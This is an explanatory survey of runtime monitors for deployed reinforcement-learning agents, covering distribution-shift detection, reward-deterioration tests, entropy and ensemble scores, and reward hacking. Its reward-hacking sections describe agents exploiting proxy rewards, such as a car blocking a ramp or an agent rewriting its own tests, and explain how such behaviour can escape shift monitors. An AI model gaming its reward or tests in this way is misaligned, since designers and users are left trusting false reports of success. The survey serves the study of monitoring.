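# Detecting distribution shift in deployed reinforcement-learning agents from their internal representations

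## Reinforcement-learning agents and the shifts they meet after training

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts and receives a number (the reward) that reflects how well things turned out, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. After deployment, the agent runs in conditions that its training only approximated. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and some try to detect it from the numbers that the agent's neural network computes as it runs.

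Spot, a four-legged inspection robot from Boston Dynamics, walks partly under the control of a reinforcement-learning agent. According to the company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, its engineers ran over a million simulations with random stair dimensions, ground friction and terrain roughness, and rewarded the agent for following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. Customers now send Spot through factories and frozen mines. One inspection route takes it over the edge of a liquid container, where the floor may be wet or greasy. When a robot falls in a way that a simulator can reproduce, the engineers add the fall to the training or test set, but this handles only failures that somebody has already seen. If a joint wears out, a sensor drifts or the robot meets a floor that nobody thought to simulate, the agent keeps issuing commands whether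 or not its training covered the situation.

A monitor is a second system that runs beside the agent to detect these shifts. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) built one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose controllers learned to move in simulation. It compares the robot's readings of its own joints and body with a learned model of normal motion fifty times a second, and a large enough mismatch triggers a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement. The team tested it with added payloads, pushes, collisions, motor failures, delayed signals and sensor noise. RAPT does not read the network that controls the robot, but a monitor that does has the same job. It reduces the present situation to an anomaly score, which should rise as the situation departs from training, and raises an alarm once the score passes a threshold.

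### Inside the agent

LunarLander is a small simulated task in which an agent must land a spacecraft gently. At every time step the agent receives an observation of eight numbers, which give the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. The agent then takes one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The simulator moves the craft and returns a reward, which is positive for progress towards a soft landing and strongly negative for a crash. One full run is called an episode. *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for shift detectors, caps each episode at 500 steps (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026).

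The policy is the trained function, here a neural network, that maps observations to actions. A state is the actual condition of the world, and an observation is what the sensors measure of it. The transition function, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The goal of training is the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the discounted sum of the rewards $r_t$ over time, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms find a policy that earns high reward under $P$ without learning $P$ explicitly, and if $P$ changes after deployment, the policy stays as it was.

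The reward may give no warning of a shift either, because it is only a measurable proxy for what the designers want. A deployed agent often receives no reward. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that computing the reward in the field can require human supervision or costly external monitoring.

The policy network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations. In LunarLander, the network takes eight numbers as input and outputs four, one per action, which are either probabilities or estimates of the reward each action will eventually bring. The layer just below the output is the penultimate layer, and its activations are the policy features. For an observation $o$ with features $\phi(o)$,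 a typical output layer computes $W\phi(o) + b$, where the weights $W$ and $b$ are fixed after training.

Researchers usually monitor the features $\phi(o)$ because the observation can influence the action only through them, so any change in the input that alters what the agent does at that step must also alter the features. The features are also few, perhaps some hundreds of numbers compared with tens of thousands in a camera image, which makes it practical to estimate their normal range. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), for instance, measures how far the features of a new observation lie from those of training. But if the lower layers have discarded the information that changed, a monitor that uses only the features cannot detect the change. A manufacturer may also keep the network private, as Müller and colleagues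 note. In that case only a trajectory monitor is possible, which uses observations, actions and sometimes rewards.

### Four kinds of shift

An observation, transition or episode is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training conditions would rarely or never produce it. This definition is loose, and the field has not agreed on a tighter one. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why existing detectors tend to catch one cause of OOD data and miss others.

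Sometimes the environment behaves as before, but the agent acts on false observations of it. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call this a sensory anomaly in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, giving the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens.

Brakes that lose power change the dynamics, $P$. Each observation may look ordinary, but commands no longer have their usual results. In one OOD-RL-Bench fault, an engine control sticks, so the log records the policy's command to fire the left engine while the craft keeps firing another. A different fault builds up over 200 steps and is almost indistinguishable from normal flight early on.

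A lander that starts its descent upside down obeys the same physics as in training, but the policy has had little or no practice in that state. A monitor that only checks whether each state follows from the last will miss this shift if its predictions stay accurate there. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect such cases by adding a score for how unusual each state-action pair is, but it brought no discernible gain. However, their study concentrated on faults in sensors, actuators and dynamics, so it hardly tested the case that the score targets.

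An agent's learned goal can also stop matching the intended one while the world still looks familiar. Suppose a warehouse robot learned to carry parcels to the loading bay, which in training was always at the east end of the hall, and the firm then moves the bay to the west end. The sensors and motors work, the shelves and parcels look the same, and the robot still carries every parcel smoothly to the east end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent under shift competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Prashant and colleagues count a transition as OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. By that test, moving the bay causes almost no shift.

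### Why odd images are an easier problem

Much of the work on detecting unusual inputs was developed for image classifiers, whose outputs don't affect the images they receive next. A reinforcement-learning agent's actions do affect its next inputs, so its response to a small shift can cause a much larger one. Müller and colleagues describe a robot that drives over a shelf because somebody has moved it; the products fall off, block the robot's way and damage it. OOD-RL-Bench applies its actuator and dynamics faults while the policy is running, because editing a recorded episode afterwards would leave out the agent's response.

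Consecutive readings also depend on one another, so a thousand steps provide far less evidence than a thousand independent readings would. A smudged lens, for example, puts the same systematic error into every frame. When Nasvytis and colleagues added noise in which each value carried over part of an earlier one, the leading detectors of the time failed to identify it. Those detectors judged each step separately by comparing the new state with a prediction, and a slowly changing error may barely affect a one-step prediction.

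That result supports a criticism that Müller and colleagues made two years earlier in a short position paper with no experiments. They argued that most published work on anomalies in reinforcement learning was really ordinary pattern recognition. The studies added random noise, flipped images upside down or spliced in frames from another environment, and a standard vision model could probably have caught much of this without any information about the agent. Müller and colleagues made the same criticism of Zhang and colleagues' detector, because it evaluates each observation separately.

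Instead, they wanted anomalies that belong to the task, such as road workers or unfamiliar signs, and that can develop in the middle of an episode. Formally, they assume a hidden context $c$ that determines both the dynamics and the observations. The detector needs a density $p$ with $p(c) > p(c')$ for every normal context $c$ and every anomalous context $c'$. It never observes the context, so it has to infer it from what the agent encounters. Because the context can change within an episode, the detector has to raise the alarm within time steps.

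The same paper describes a tension between robustness and detection that matters for monitors of internal representations. Engineers make policies robust by training them to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task, such as the scenery beside a highway. A driving agent whose only goal is to get from one place to another may then also ignore the signs of a forest fire. Müller and colleagues left open whether methods that improve generalization make detection worse, but they concluded that an agent should be able to act sensibly in a new situation and still report that it is new.

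### Has the input changed, will the agent fail, is the goal wrong?

A single alarm can conflate these three questions, and papers on monitoring often do too. Work on supervised vision separates changed inputs from upcoming failures most clearly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, treat OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors, because a model may handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and may fail on familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) formalizes this distinction. If $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer for input $x$, the scope of a model $f$ is the set of inputs where $f(x) = \Omega(x)$, and an ideal failure monitor flags everything outside that set. Because the scope depends on the model, retraining changes which inputs the monitor should flag, even if the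 inputs stay the same.

An agent rarely has only one right action at each step, and it can recover from a poor one, so failure is better judged over the whole episode. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) takes this view of vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Under this view, the monitor should separate successful episodes from failed ones, and do so early.

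An agent can meet unfamiliar input without failing. Spot may walk well on a floor unlike any in its simulations, and an alarm there would correctly detect the unfamiliar floor but would be a false warning of failure. On the G1, RAPT exposed badly tuned wrist controls that had gone unnoticed during integration, which is useful to know before anything breaks. Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous, but add that nobody can judge the danger of an anomaly that nobody has detected.

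Detecting failures is another reason to look inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) targets images that look valid and yield confident estimates, even though the internal features such estimates normally rely on are missing. A check on the input or the output alone could accept such an image.

A monitor cannot detect that the warehouse robot has the wrong goal unless somebody supplies information about where the parcels should go now. The robot does not stumble or hesitate, and a monitor that learned what successful deliveries looked like when the bay was in the east could well report success. Good results at recognizing unfamiliar inputs are therefore weak evidence that a monitor would detect a wrong goal.

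### How to score a monitor

A monitor might give four normal episodes anomaly scores of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and five anomalous ones scores of 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. With the alarm threshold at 4.5, it flags four of the five anomalous episodes, a true-positive rate of 80%, and one of the four normal ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches all five anomalous episodes but raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

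AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the anomalous episode scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

Detection delay is the time between the start of a shift and the first alarm. If a motor fails at step 200 and the score first passes the threshold at step 230, the delay is 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds for a robot that runs at 50 steps a second. Studies differ in how they count shifts that never trigger an alarm. OOD-RL-Bench counts the delay as lasting to the end of the episode, whereas *Progress Probes* averages the detection time only over the failures that the monitor caught, which can make a monitor look better than it is if it catches only the early, easy ones. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise alarms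 late. The detector with the best average AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench took 272 steps on average out of a possible 334, because its threshold was set to the highest score it had produced on held-out normal data.

Hardware trials often include few runs. In its trials, RAPT, together with a simple check on permitted sensor ranges, flagged 56 of 63 anomalous runs (88.9%) and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs (6.7%). Because there were so few normal runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate extends from under 1% to about 32%. The false alarm came in a ten-minute run which, at 50 readings a second, contained about 30,000 opportunities for a false alarm. The reported rate therefore depends heavily on whether a study counts false alarms per step or per episode.

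Anomaly scores tend to drift as an episode goes on, even when nothing is wrong, and this can also inflate AUROC. For OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues took clean LunarLander episodes, labelled the last two thirds of each as anomalous, and found that a detector based on how fast nearby trajectories diverge reached an AUROC of 0.81 with no anomaly present. In their later study of six environments, eight of 15 detectors falsely detected a shift in clean runs. To correct for drift, they compare a step in a faulty episode, such as step 300, with the same step in a clean episode that starts from the same random seed. On real faults, this cut the divergence detector's average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, close to chance. Results from studies that compare late steps with early ones in the same episode may partly reflect the same drift.

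## What monitoring reward can and cannot detect

If a deployed agent still receives a reward, the obvious way to detect a problem is to watch for a drop in reward. This requires no access to the network and measures performance directly, whereas an unusual activation may not affect performance. The first difficulty is that rewards, like anomaly scores, vary during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a drop may be normal variation.

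### A test for falling rewards

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for whether a trained agent's recent rewards are lower than those recorded over many normal episodes after training. Most standard tests assume that measurements are independent and identically distributed, but rewards within an episode are neither. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-dimensional cheetah must run as fast as it can for 1,000 steps, the variance of the reward changes throughout the episode, and rewards hundreds of steps apart are still correlated. For example, a stumble can lower the reward for many steps afterwards.

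A simple remedy is to add up the reward in each episode and treat the total as one measurement, since separate episodes can be independent. However, this discards information about what happened inside the episode, and the monitor has to wait for the episode to end. Greenberg and Mannor instead treat an episode of $T$ steps as a list $X$ of $T$ rewards. From the reference episodes they estimate the normal mean at each step and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, which records how much each step's reward varies and how it varies together with the others. They then look for a fall of the same size in the mean reward at every step. If the rewards are jointly normal, the most powerful test for such a fall computes

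$$s = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} X,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and declares a deterioration if $s$ is below a threshold. This is a weighted sum of the rewards, and noisy steps generally get less weight.

Suppose an episode has only two steps, whose rewards vary independently with variances of 1 and 100, so the weights are 1 and 0.01. If both rewards fall by 1, their plain sum falls by 2. Its standard deviation is about 10, so that is a fall of only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum falls by about one standard deviation. The number of episodes a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the fall in standard deviations, so the weighted test needs about 1/25 as many. Real rewards are rarely normally distributed, but Greenberg and Mannor prove that, over many episodes, their test is still at least as powerful as a test on the mean reward.

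A monitor that repeats its test often enough will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Twenty independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 64% chance of producing at least one, and in some of these experiments the monitor ran 20 tests per episode. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold with a bootstrap, which estimates the effects of chance by resampling recorded data. They draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, to preserve the correlations between steps within an episode, and join them into a long artificial run in which nothing has gone wrong. They apply the full monitor to this run and record its smallest p-value, the most alarming result. After many repetitions, they choose the threshold that only 5% of the artificial runs would have crossed. The 5% false-alarm rate therefore applies to a whole run of 30 or 50 episodes, however many tests the monitor performs.

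Greenberg and Mannor tried the method on HalfCheetah, on Pendulum, where the agent must keep a pole upright, and on Humanoid, where a simulated person must walk without falling. False-alarm rates stayed close to 5%. They then changed gravity, masses and limb lengths, added noise to actions, or raised the penalty for using force. Their tests detected every increase in the penalty, usually within a few episodes, while three standard tests detected few. A test on the mean reward missed the change in Pendulum even when the penalty was tripled. In HalfCheetah, later steps are noisier, and in some scenarios the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes.

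The higher penalty lowers the reward without changing what the agent observes or does, so it suits the method well, but no monitor of the agent's activations could have detected it. The method had more trouble detecting a longer pole in Pendulum, which lowered some rewards but slightly raised those with the largest weights. To address this, Greenberg and Mannor ran a variant of their test in parallel with standard ones, and this combination was the only option that performed well in every scenario.

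### How many episodes the evidence takes

Suppose the total reward per episode falls by half a standard deviation, and a monitor averages $n$ independent episodes. The fall is then $0.5\sqrt{n}$ standard errors of that average. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs a result 1.645 standard errors below normal. To get one 90% of the time, the true fall has to be another 1.282 standard errors larger, so

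$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 34.3.$$

The monitor therefore needs 35 episodes, which is almost six hours for a robot whose inspection rounds take ten minutes each. That figure applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. If repeated testing requires a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, the monitor needs 77 episodes. Large failures are much easier to detect, and a fall of five standard deviations is clear after one episode. Weighting the steps can also greatly reduce the number of episodes needed, but only if some steps are much less noisy than others.

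*The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), a preprint covering 168 trials with disturbed agents, found similar delays. A monitor based on reward took a median of 184 observation windows to detect the disturbance, while a measure of how the agent and its environment interact, computed from individual transitions, took 42. The preprint attributes the gap to reward adding up effects over an episode, so damage must accumulate before the total changes. But the alarm rule was a simple band of three standard deviations, and a weighted test might have narrowed the gap.

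Monitoring reward is harder still with teams of agents. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when one agent changes its policy, the rewards of the others can change too. A fall in one robot's reward may therefore be caused by a change in another robot's policy.

### When reward is missing, sparse or late

Monitoring reward works only if somebody measures the reward after deployment. Research on "monitored" decision processes separates the task's reward from its measurement. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a human supervisor scores an agent's work and then leaves. The task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same scores, but the agent no longer receives them. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) discusses one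 response, which is to learn a model of the reward while scores are available and use its estimates afterwards. A shift monitor that relies on these estimates can still fail, because the reward model has also learned from past conditions and may be wrong in new ones.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes missing rewards from sparse ones. With a sparse reward, the agent receives a number at every step, but the number is almost always zero. A delivery robot might receive 1 for each parcel that arrives and 0 otherwise. If its success rate drops from 95% to 85%, its failure rate triples, but a test with the same error rates as before needs about 70 deliveries to detect the change. Greenberg and Mannor's weights don't help here, because there are no steps with less noisy rewards to favour.

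Reward can also fall too late to be useful. In LunarLander, the large penalty comes with the crash, so an alarm at that point can only prevent the next crash. But the fall in reward does not always come too late. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole in Pendulum, their test detected small drops in reward at the heavily weighted steps, even though the average reward had gone up.

The hardest shifts to detect have no effect until conditions change again. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls this dormant drift, where the original system and the changed one can produce identical trajectories under the deployed policy. A vehicle whose brakes have lost half their maximum force will behave normally for as long as the policy brakes gently. Reading the network's activations does not help, because identical observations produce identical activations. To detect the weak brakes before an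 emergency, somebody has to test them, or the vehicle has to brake hard on purpose.

### When the reward is a proxy

In the cases so far, any available reward measured what the designers wanted. Often, though, the reward is only a proxy, and the agent may learn to score well on it while doing badly on the true reward. This is called reward hacking, and monitoring the proxy reward then wrongly suggests that the agent is working as intended.

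*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted to minimize the average commute time but trained the agent to maximize the average speed of all the cars. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop before merging, because then none of the cars on the highway had to slow down.

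A made-up example shows how far the two rewards can diverge. Nine cars are driving along three kilometres of highway, and a tenth is waiting on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, it travels at 20 metres per second and takes 150 seconds, while the others travel at 25 metres per second and take 120. The average speed is 24.5 metres per second and the average commute is 123 seconds. If the tenth car stays on the ramp, the others can travel at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. The average speed rises to 27 metres per second, even with the stopped car counted as zero. The tenth car never arrives, but even if the simulation ends after half an hour and counts it as arriving then, the average commute is 270 seconds. A monitor that tracked average speed would record a 10% improvement, although the average commute had more than doubled.

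Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID-19 lockdown policy, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others substituted one measure for another, such as average speed for commuting time, or measured the right thing in only part of the environment. The researchers then varied the size of the policy networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a qualitative change in behaviour, such as the switch from merging to stopping, so testing only the smaller networks would have given a designer little warning.

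These results depend on which reward is treated as the true one. In Pan and colleagues' insulin task, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient who cannot afford much insulin. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses an insulin task that it traces to the same work, but there the true reward is health and the proxy puts more weight on saving money. Neither choice is absurd, and the designers have to make it themselves because monitoring cannot determine which reward is the true one.

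A proxy can look good when the designers choose it. Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of their tasks, including some where hacking occurred. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this fact. They start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimized for the proxy, achieves less true reward than the base policy:

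$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R),$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $J$ is the (normalized) expected discounted sum. Among human drivers, higher speeds do go with shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation provides no information about what happens when a car does. In their traffic simulation, true reward fell from −2,280 for the base policy to −57,380 for a policy that optimized the proxy without restraint.

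A better proxy helps, but it rarely removes the problem. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as hackable if it ever ranks one policy above another that is better by the true reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that, by this strict standard, exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that such a pair of policies can exist whether the policy that training produces is good, bad or catastrophic. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more useful for monitoring because it applies to the policy that somebody is about to deploy.

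Large language models have the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes both human ratings and automatic checks as proxies, since an automatic check may accept a correct guess with invented reasoning. An agent with access to its own tests can also rewrite them, and a monitor that counts passed tests then records a success. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* extends the argument to deployed agents that follow written instructions. These instructions leave out much of what the user wants, so an agent can follow them exactly and still do the wrong thing.

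One possible defence is to give reward less weight where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does this during training wherever multiple value estimates or simulated human raters disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid worlds. But the method works only when wrong rewards are also uncertain. Raters and value estimates can all agree on the average speed of ten cars, so disagreement would not reveal the car on the ramp.

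The more dependable remedy is to measure other things alongside reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone earns reward for covering users on the ground and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. A log of battery levels would reveal this problem immediately.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

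Pan and colleagues also asked whether a monitor could detect reward hacking without the true reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, gives a detector a trusted policy that humans have verified to be acceptable though not optimal. The detector must then classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled these policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

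The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities it gives each action with those the trusted policy would give in the same state. If the unknown policy stops the car where the trusted one would accelerate, the distance between the two sets of probabilities is large. The detectors measure this distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, two standard measures of how much probability distributions differ. The anomaly score is either the mean or the range of these distances over the run. None of the detectors uses hidden activations.

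| Task (AUROC) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed in place of commute | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task. For the car that stops on the ramp, the two detectors that use the mean were close to chance. The range did much better on the COVID-19 task than either of those detectors, but nobody could have known to choose it without labelled examples of the problem. The scores are also imprecise because there were few policies to compare. The COVID-19 task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, so each of the 42 pairs accounts for 0.024 of the AUROC.

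Laidlaw and colleagues' work suggests one reason why comparing actions step by step can fail. In their insulin task, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy looks similar at each step, but the small differences add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. When they trained policies with a penalty for choosing different actions from the base policy, the best true reward was −73,400, no better than the base policy's −72,600. A penalty for reaching different states and actions overall gave −47,600. These experiments trained policies and did not test a monitor, but a detector that compares the states a policy reaches should have the same advantage.

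Polynomaly also differs from deployment monitoring because it evaluates a complete policy from several runs, much like an inspection before release. It does not test whether a detector can identify when a working agent starts to fail.

### Shift and harm are separate questions

Reward hacking can begin in training, and this limits what any shift detector can do. If the policy learned during training to stop the merging car, its training data already contain the activations that go with stopping. A detector fitted to those data will correctly give the same behaviour a low anomaly score after deployment, because nothing has shifted.

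Distribution shift and harm can occur together or separately. Harm here means a loss of true reward compared with an acceptable policy.

| Case | Example | Proxy reward | Activations, compared with training | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, no harm | A routine inspection round | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Shift, no harm | A robot walks well on an unfamiliar floor | Normal | Often unusual | Normal |
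| Shift and harm | A motor loses power | Usually falls, perhaps late | Often unusual, perhaps early | Falls |
| Harm, no shift | A car blocks the ramp, as it did in training | High | Normal | Low |

Activations are most useful when a shift causes harm, because they may change before the reward does. But they can miss harmful shifts, as with the warehouse robot that keeps carrying parcels to the old loading bay. A count of parcels reaching the new bay would immediately fall to zero, so in this case a good measure of the outcome is more useful than any amount of access to the network.

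The warehouse robot's problem is goal misgeneralization, which the literature does not always separate from reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* discusses them as different problems, Wang and colleagues list them among synonymous or closely related terms, and Singha treats them as two names for one thing. The difference matters for monitoring because the robot's reward was adequate in training and its behaviour became wrong only when the bay moved, so there is at least a change to look for. There is no such change with the car on the ramp, which was doing the wrong thing from its first day in service.

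A monitor can detect harm without a shift only if it has information from outside the agent's own training record. This information can be a measurement of the true reward, such as commuting times, or labelled examples of reward hacking, which some activation monitors for language-model agents learn from. It can also be a different reference for what is normal. A car stopped on the ramp is ordinary in the agent's training but very unusual in human driving, and Laidlaw and colleagues' method relies on the comparison with human driving. The method has to compare behaviour because the hidden units of two separately trained networks generally do not correspond, so a monitor cannot simply subtract a trusted policy's activations from those of the policy it is checking.

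The same problem arises when a company replaces its policy with a larger one. It must then refit its shift detector to the new network's training data, so the detector treats any reward hacking that came with the larger network as normal. Average speed goes up, anomaly scores stay low, and the company may not learn of the problem until someone on the ramp complains.

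## Comparing a policy's outputs and activations with those seen in training

Without rewards, a monitor needs another record of normal operation, which the policy network can provide. Engineers run the trained policy in its training conditions, save the network's outputs and activations, and compare them with those from deployment. The monitors that need the least extra computation use only the outputs, which the agent already computes.

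### Entropy of the action probabilities

Many policies output a probability for each action and then draw an action at random according to those probabilities. Their entropy in state $s$,

$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

measures how random the choice is. If a LunarLander policy gives each of its four actions a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible value. If it gives the main engine 0.97 and the other actions 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

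Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed using the policy's entropy as an anomaly score in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, and called the method PEOC. They reasoned that good agents rarely act at random, so training should lower the entropy in the states the agent visits. If entropy stays higher in other states, high entropy indicates an unfamiliar state. The method needs no stored training data and no separate model of what is normal.

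The researchers tested it on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right of the level. A program generates the levels, so they could train each agent on just four levels and then show it new ones. They trained 40 agents for 2.5 million steps each and kept the eight that had learned to collect the maximum reward. For each of those eight, the detectors had to separate about 10,000 frames of the training levels from about 10,000 frames of new levels.

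The researchers compared PEOC with three detectors that use only the frames. One was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training frames. It gives a high score to any frame it reconstructs badly. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn to separate the training frames from artificial outliers.

| Detector | Median AUROC over eight agents |
|---|---|
| Entropy, policy after its first update | 0.74 |
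| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy, fully trained policy | 0.63 |

The best detector used a copy of the policy from after its first update, when training was less than 1% complete. This is hard to reconcile with the argument behind PEOC, because so little training is very unlikely to have made the policy confident in familiar states. To use this score, an engineer would have to keep the early copy and run it alongside the deployed policy as a separate novelty detector.

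With the fully trained policy, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, depending on the agent. Entropy on the training levels fell during training, as Sedlmeier and colleagues had predicted. But the detector works well only if entropy also stays high on new levels, and the low AUROC suggests that it often fell there too. They tentatively suggest that the network first learns general image features and later concentrates on those that matter for playing well, which may be less useful for recognizing new levels.

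The test also counts every new level as anomalous, including any that the agent can play well. If a policy generalizes to a new level, its confidence there is justified but still lowers PEOC's AUROC. Entropy might therefore be better for predicting failures than for detecting new levels, but the experiment did not measure how well it predicts failures.

Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. If an agent can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, it may give each action a probability of one half. Training algorithms often add a bonus for entropy to keep the agent exploring, too. For many robot policies, entropy provides no information about shift. Robot policies usually output continuous commands, such as motor torques, and many draw each command from a normal distribution whose spread is fixed after training, so the entropy is the same in every state.

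PEOC also scores every frame separately. Three of the four researchers who developed it later co-wrote the position paper by Müller and colleagues that criticized this way of evaluating observations.

### Disagreement among value estimates

Some agents output estimates of each action's value instead of probabilities, and choose the action with the highest estimate. For these agents, Sedlmeier and colleagues had already developed a method based on the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates. If $K$ networks give the estimates $Q_1(s,a), \dots, Q_K(s,a)$, a simple measure of their disagreement is the variance

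$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(Q_k(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is their mean. Suppose five networks estimate the value of firing the lander's main engine. In a familiar state they might give 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, which has a variance of 0.4. In a state that none of them met in training, they might give −4, 2, 9, 13 and 15, with a variance of 50. Training pulled the networks towards the same answer in the familiar state, but elsewhere their answers depend on their different starting weights and training samples.

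Monte Carlo dropout produces several estimates with less computation by running one network repeatedly and switching off a random selection of its units each time. Sedlmeier and colleagues found in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that disagreement among estimates could separate familiar from unfamiliar states. During training, estimates from bootstrapping, which trains each estimator on a different random sample of the data, tended to be more reliable than those from dropout.

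Sedlmeier and colleagues later said they developed PEOC partly because the method was limited to value-based agents. But many agents that output probabilities also train a value network alongside the policy, and an engineer could train several of these and keep them after deployment. This would take more computation at every step, and the networks could still give the same wrong answer, especially if they share an architecture and learned from the same limited experience.

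### Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

The output layer turns the policy features $\phi$ into one score per action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, and the calculation includes no test of whether the features resemble those seen in training.

Suppose a car's policy chooses between braking and accelerating, and the probability of braking is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the braking score minus the accelerating score. Suppose also that $z = w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ is the vector of activations and $w$ is a fixed vector of weights, with no constant term. If a familiar observation gives $z = 2$, the policy brakes with a probability of 88%, and the entropy is 0.37 nats. If an unfamiliar observation produces the same pattern of activations five times as strongly, $z$ is 10,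 the probability of braking rises to 99.995%, and the entropy falls to 0.0005 nats. The activations are now far outside their training range, but judged by entropy, the unfamiliar observation looks more normal than the familiar one.

A policy can easily become overconfident far from its training data when it relies on sensors with no fixed upper limit, such as a velocity reading. Many policy networks use rectified linear units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. If an observation keeps moving away from the training data in a straight line, the network's action scores eventually change linearly. The gap between the highest score and the rest then usually keeps growing, so the probability of the highest-scoring action approaches 1. This argument applies less directly to camera pixels because their range is fixed.

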